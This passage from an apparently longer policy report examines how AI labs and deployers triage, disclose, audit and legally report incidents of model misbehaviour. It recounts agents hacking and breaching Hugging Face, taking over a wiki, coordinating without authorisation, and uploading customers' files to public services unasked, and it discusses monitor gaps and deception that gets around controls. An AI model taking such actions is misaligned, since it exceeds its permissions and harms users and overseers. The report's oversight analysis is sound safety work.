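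It's less clear whether the rule would have required a pause on 27 June. Read literally, it would have, because staff had confirmed that the activity was real. But someone running a hacking test could call an alert about hacking "false" because they expected the behaviour. OpenAI could close this loophole by counting an alert as false only if the event didn't happen or the task explicitly allowed it. The company also describes the rule as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning, but the 27 June alert came from a network security tool, so the rule should cover both kinds of alert.

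The rule's cost depends on how often staff have to pause and for how long. Suppose a lab gets 20 severe alerts a week and can't rule out eight of them in time. If each pause costs $5,000, the rule costs about $2.1 million a year and pays for itself by preventing one $20 million breach every nine or ten years. At $50,000 per pause, it would have to prevent about one such breach every year.

Staff will be tempted to declare an alert false in the 29th minute, especially if a pause would anger the researchers whose work it interrupts. A lab could discourage this by having someone else review a sample of those decisions. It also needs to decide who can restart a test. OpenAI resumed its evaluations in July without understanding what the agents were doing, and it plans to specify who can pause activity and who can approve restarting it. It is also drafting a list of behaviours that staff must escalate,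 including unauthorised coordination between agents, which would have covered the message board in May.

### Deadlines for disclosure

OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it hadn't told the public about its agents' activity on the German wiki, and promised a framework for disclosing such cases (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). It published the framework 11 days later. According to Fried and Sabin, any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks.

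| Track | OpenAI's target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, usually a complex case that involves other organisations | Longer, though OpenAI may publish an initial notice |

Security or legal obligations can delay the details on any track. It's also unclear whether the target time is counted from when an employee flags a case or from when reviewers assign it to a track. If it's counted from assignment, a case could wait months to be assigned without missing its target.

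The first six disclosures suggest that finding a problem can take longer than investigating it. OpenAI wrote in September that it had observed the behaviour within the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin report that the earliest incident happened the previous October. Both accounts can be true if staff discovered the October incident months later.

Several of the incidents closely resemble the bookkeeping assistant's upload. In October and January, models put data and an image on public file-hosting services without asking the user, to get citations or image-search results. In another case, agents working together uploaded a workbook to share it, despite instructions to use only local files. The framework gives employees a way to report behaviour like this even without a break-in or a customer complaint.

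The main weakness is that OpenAI chooses which cases to publish. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's view that decisions about AI should draw on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves". Outsiders can examine the six published cases, but they can't tell how many OpenAI considered. The company could publish the number of cases that employees flagged and reviewers rejected, and let an independent reviewer read a sample of the rejected ones. This would take little extra work because OpenAI needs to keep these records anyway.

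Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leaders. This helps if a middle manager has suppressed a case, but much less if the leaders themselves want to withhold it, as some employees alleged after the wiki incident. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* offers another route, which allows anonymous reports and bans retaliation. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, welcomed the policy's separate category for AI safety concerns, which includes unsafe outputs and gaps in red-teaming. Subject experts help review these concerns, but AIWI couldn't tell whether they worked for OpenAI.

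A company that discloses its failures also risks looking worse than competitors that don't. OpenAI wants to develop common criteria with other developers and regulators, which would reduce this disadvantage. Until such criteria exist, the number of incidents a company publishes will reflect its openness more than the safety of its models.

### Written reasons and appeals

A label such as "cannot reproduce" doesn't show how hard anyone tried. Developers could require triagers to add a short explanation that a reporter can check.

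| Resolution | What the explanation should include |
|---|---|
| Cannot reproduce | Number of runs, model version, instructions and settings |
| Duplicate | Date and status of the earlier report, and the evidence that both have the same cause |
| Out of scope | The team that now has the report |
| Won't fix | Who accepted the risk, when they will reconsider it, and what customers can do meanwhile |
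| Fixed | What changed, and how many test runs showed no problem |

The forum user similarly asks for standard replies that tell reporters, for example, that their report is a duplicate. Such replies would also have helped Ayush Paul, who couldn't find out what Anthropic already knew about the web-page attack. Nobody seems to have tested whether writing down reasons improves triagers' decisions. It could make triagers more careful, or they could paste in stock phrases without thinking. Spending five minutes explaining each of 20,000 closures would take about 1,670 hours, roughly one employee's working year.

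An appeal gives the reporter a way to get a wrongly closed report reopened without publishing the flaw, as Rehberger did when he published the Files API flaw after Anthropic closed his report. Someone other than the original triager should decide the appeal, and the report should stay marked "under appeal" so that staff don't forget it. If reporters appealed 5% of 20,000 closures and each appeal took half an hour, the reviews would take 500 hours. A developer could limit reporters to one appeal unless they supply new evidence.

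Microsoft asks the person who opened a bug to approve its resolution. This is a stronger safeguard, but it would be hard to offer to millions of chatbot users. Appeals also favour people who are persistent and write well, and they don't help when the reporter doesn't know the problem is still there.

### Random audits of closed reports

A developer can look for those problems by having auditors reinvestigate a random sample of closed reports. The auditors shouldn't have worked on the original reports, and ideally they shouldn't see the original decision until they have made their own.

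Suppose a developer closes 20,000 reports in a year, and auditors recheck 300 of them and find no mistakes. That sounds like an excellent result, but some mistakes could easily be among the other 19,700. If a fraction *e* of all closures were wrong, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 would be about (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰. The highest error rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean sample is therefore:

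*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

At 95% confidence, the audit can't rule out an error rate of about 1%, so up to 200 of the 20,000 reports may have been wrongly closed. To lower that limit to 0.1%, or 20 reports, auditors would have to check about 3,000 closures without finding a mistake.

If the auditors found three mistakes in the 300, the best estimate would be 200 wrong closures, with a 95% confidence interval from about 40 to 580. That range is too wide to show whether triage had improved slightly since the previous year, but it would show that the developer has a problem. The three reports might also share a feature, such as a label or product.

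These calculations assume that auditors recognise every mistake. If they recognise only half, finding no mistakes in a sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of about 2%, or 400 reports. Auditors who repeat the triager's five test runs will probably miss the same rare behaviour, so they need more runs, better logs or a conversation with the reporter.

A developer also learns little about the most dangerous reports from a simple random sample. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 closures involve agents with access to private files. A sample of 300 would include only about 15 of them, and even if all 15 were closed correctly, as many as 180 of the 1,000 could still be wrong. If the auditors instead took 150 reports from this group and 150 from the rest, finding no errors would lower that limit to about 20. The limit for the other 19,000 would rise from about 200 to 380, which is sensible if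 mistakes there do much less harm.

Auditing 300 closures would take 600 hours at two hours per report. At a full day per report, it would take 300 working days, which is more than one employee works in a year. A developer could start with 50 reports, since even a small audit has a good chance of revealing a serious problem. If 10% of closures were wrong, a developer who checked 50 would find at least one mistake more than 99% of the time.

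### What deployers should log and pass on

Triagers can investigate the bookkeeping firm's report only if the firm has kept the evidence. For every action that affects something outside the conversation, a deployer should log the time, the model version and settings, the instructions in force, the tool the agent called, the tool's output and any outside address it contacted. It should also save what the agent read beforehand, because a web page with hidden instructions may change or disappear. The agent shouldn't be able to edit these logs.

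OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build on its models, shows why deployers can't leave triage to the developer. The monitoring system can alert a company when an agent may have misread its instructions, but the alert contains only an ID. The company uses the ID to look up the affected request and a general category for the concern. The category can be blank, particularly for customers who have arranged for OpenAI not to retain their data. OpenAI also warns that the alerts aren't a complete audit history.

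Coverage also depends on how a product connects to the model. The system doesn't monitor requests made through the Chat Completions interface. It does monitor requests made through the Responses interface, but it can automatically stop a conversation only if the product uses certain features. Monitoring also runs separately from the agent's work, so the agent may finish uploading a file before the system detects it.

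When the system stops a conversation, OpenAI advises companies to stop further actions, avoid retrying automatically, and preserve the request and response IDs, tool calls and their own records. The person responsible for the task should then compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. This is good advice for any suspicious action, even one that no monitor has flagged. OpenAI acknowledges that some flags will be wrong, so a flag is a reason to check the agent's work, not proof that it misbehaved.

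Deployers need to keep logs long enough to investigate problems that are discovered late. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false police tip, so a deployer that deletes its logs after 30 days could lose the evidence of a similar problem. But keeping logs longer creates a privacy risk, because they may contain customers' accounts or medical records. One compromise is to keep the list of actions and outside addresses for a year but delete the files themselves sooner, unless someone has reported a problem.

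A deployer should pass on to the developer any report that an agent took an action nobody asked for, even if the agent completed its task. The report should include the request IDs, a transcript without private data, the number of test runs and the number in which the problem appeared. It should also include who else might be at risk, which the developer may not be able to work out from the transcript.

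### What integrators can ask for in contracts

An integrator could ask a developer to accept some of these duties by contract. The table lists terms that would address problems found in earlier cases and studies.

| The developer agrees to | Why the integrator needs it |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge reports about model behaviour within three business days and name a contact | Otherwise it may get only an automated reply |
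| Explain each closure and consider an appeal | It can't see the developer's tracker |
| Announce changes to the model, and keep the old version available for testing | A problem may appear in only one version |
| Look up a request by its ID, with the integrator's consent | Privacy rules may stop triagers from viewing the conversation |
| Warn the integrator about serious known problems | It may need to protect its customers before a fix is ready |
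| Allow good-faith testing and warnings to customers | Usage rules or confidentiality terms may forbid them |

A firm with 20 employees has little power to negotiate with a company the size of OpenAI or Google. Large customers such as banks and hospitals have a better chance, and smaller ones would benefit if a developer then added the terms to its standard contract. A small integrator can also compare developers on these points before choosing a model, and build its product so that it can switch to another one later.

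The integrator should accept matching duties, such as keeping logs and forwarding its customers' reports. A contract that lets the integrator blame the developer for everything would encourage the two to argue about responsibility while the uploads continue.

### Which incidents does the law require companies to report?

Most anomaly reports don't have to go to a regulator, because the main AI rules in the EU, California and New York require reporting only for serious incidents.

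| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law, 10 days for a death, 15 days for others | Start date uncertain |
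| EU AI Act, Article 55, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| EU code of practice for those models | Serious incidents, including major cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for others | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53, for frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
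| New York's RAISE Act, for frontier models | Incidents similar to those in California's law | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* allows a company to meet the reporting deadline with an incomplete first report while it continues to investigate. Until the company has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. This matters because a quick repair can destroy evidence.

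It is unclear when Article 73's reporting duty starts because the EU amended the AI Act in July. The duty was originally set to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the delayed sections contain the rules that define a high-risk system, so the reporting duty may not apply to any system until December 2027. The European Commission has issued draft guidance and a reporting template, which companies can use to prepare.

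The amendments also changed who receives some reports. The EU's AI Office will receive serious incident reports about systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and about systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. Reports about other high-risk systems will generally go to national authorities.

The European rules have a gap for unreleased models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market. The research model that did most of the hacking was never on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so OpenAI may still have had to report the breach if it had already released that model in the EU.

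California's law doesn't limit incident reports to released models, but it sets a high threshold. It covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

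The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the fourth category might apply, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the exclusion applies. Large developers must also regularly send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but these summaries don't have to describe individual anomalies.

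The bookkeeping assistant's upload probably wouldn't have to be reported under any of these AI laws. If the spreadsheet contained personal data, EU data protection law might still require a report, usually within 72 hours. Deployers therefore shouldn't assume they have no legal duty just because the AI rules don't apply.

Triage can affect whether a company meets its legal deadlines. The 15 days in Article 73 start when the company becomes aware of the serious incident, and a regulator could argue that the company was aware as soon as an on-call engineer confirmed it. If the report then sits in the wrong queue, most of the 15 days could pass before a lawyer sees it. Labs could avoid this by adding a question about legal reporting to the intake form and by applying the same internal deadlines to unreleased models. FLARE-AI doesn't format reports for regulators, so labs can't rely on it for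 this.

### False alarms, cost and dangerous details

More reports and stricter pause rules will produce more false alarms, and people who deal with too many tend to stop taking them seriously. This is a good reason to limit automatic pauses to the most severe alerts and to measure how many are false. A few unnecessary pauses don't justify dropping the rule, because preventing one major breach can outweigh many of them.

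Under the assumptions above, written reasons, appeals and an audit of 300 reports would take about 2,770 hours a year for 20,000 closures. That is less than the work of two full-time employees, which a large lab can easily afford. A small deployer with 40 reports a year doesn't need the same system, because one person could explain every closure and a colleague could reread all 40 reports in a few days. Fixing the problems that these checks uncover would take more work, but those problems would exist without the checks.

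A stronger objection is that reports can contain dangerous details. A report about a jailbreak may include instructions for building a weapon, and a database of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, and reporters control who receives them. But each recipient still has to keep the report secure, and if it goes to ten companies, one careless company could leak it.

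Developers can reduce the risk by restricting access to the method separately from the rest of the report. Many employees could see that a report exists, which model it affects, how severe it is and who owns it, while only a few could open the working prompt. A lab that restricts the entire report may keep the method safe but recreate the problem of June 2026, when leaders didn't know what other staff had found. Reporters could also tell other developers what kind of weakness they found and share the prompt only with those who confirm they need it.

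### The liability incentive

Fear of lawsuits may already discourage developers from recording known dangers, and the changes proposed here would create many more such records. A "won't fix" decision with a name, a date and an explanation might be strong evidence for an injured customer's lawyer. Company lawyers may therefore prefer that staff discuss problems by phone, describe them vaguely or leave them out of the tracker.

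An empty tracker may not protect a company. A court may ask what the company should have known as well as what it knew, and chat messages and logs can reveal that staff had seen a problem. Fifteen US states told OpenAI to preserve its documents after the breach, according to The Next Web. Deleting records after such a demand can create a new legal problem.

Whether a record raises or lowers the company's expected damages depends on what it does with the information. Suppose recording and investigating a problem reduces the chance of harm by a fraction *a*, but the record increases the damages by a fraction *b* if harm still occurs. The record lowers the expected damages when:

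(1 − *a*) × (1 + *b*) < 1

If the investigation halves the chance of harm, the record lowers expected damages unless it more than doubles what the company would expect to pay if harm occurred. If the investigation reduces the chance by only 10%, an increase of just over 11% in that amount makes it cheaper for the company not to record the problem. A company does worst if it records problems and then ignores them, because it creates evidence against itself without fixing anything. The calculation leaves out harm for which nobody successfully sues, so not recording a problem can be cheaper for the company but much worse for the public.

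Legislators could weaken the incentive by protecting some records. In US health care, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps certain safety analyses confidential and out of most lawsuits, but it doesn't protect the original medical records. A similar law for AI could protect the findings of a closure audit while leaving the original reports and logs available to courts. The protection would have to be narrow, because broad protection would let companies hide evidence of negligence by calling it a safety review.

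Companies can also change who controls the records. AIWI worried that OpenAI's legal team was so heavily involved in handling employees' concerns that it could create conflicts of interest, and it welcomed the company's decision to give its compliance team the central role. Likewise, in triage, lawyers should advise on what the company must disclose and preserve, but they shouldn't decide whether an engineer may record an anomaly, such as a model uploading a customer's accounts.
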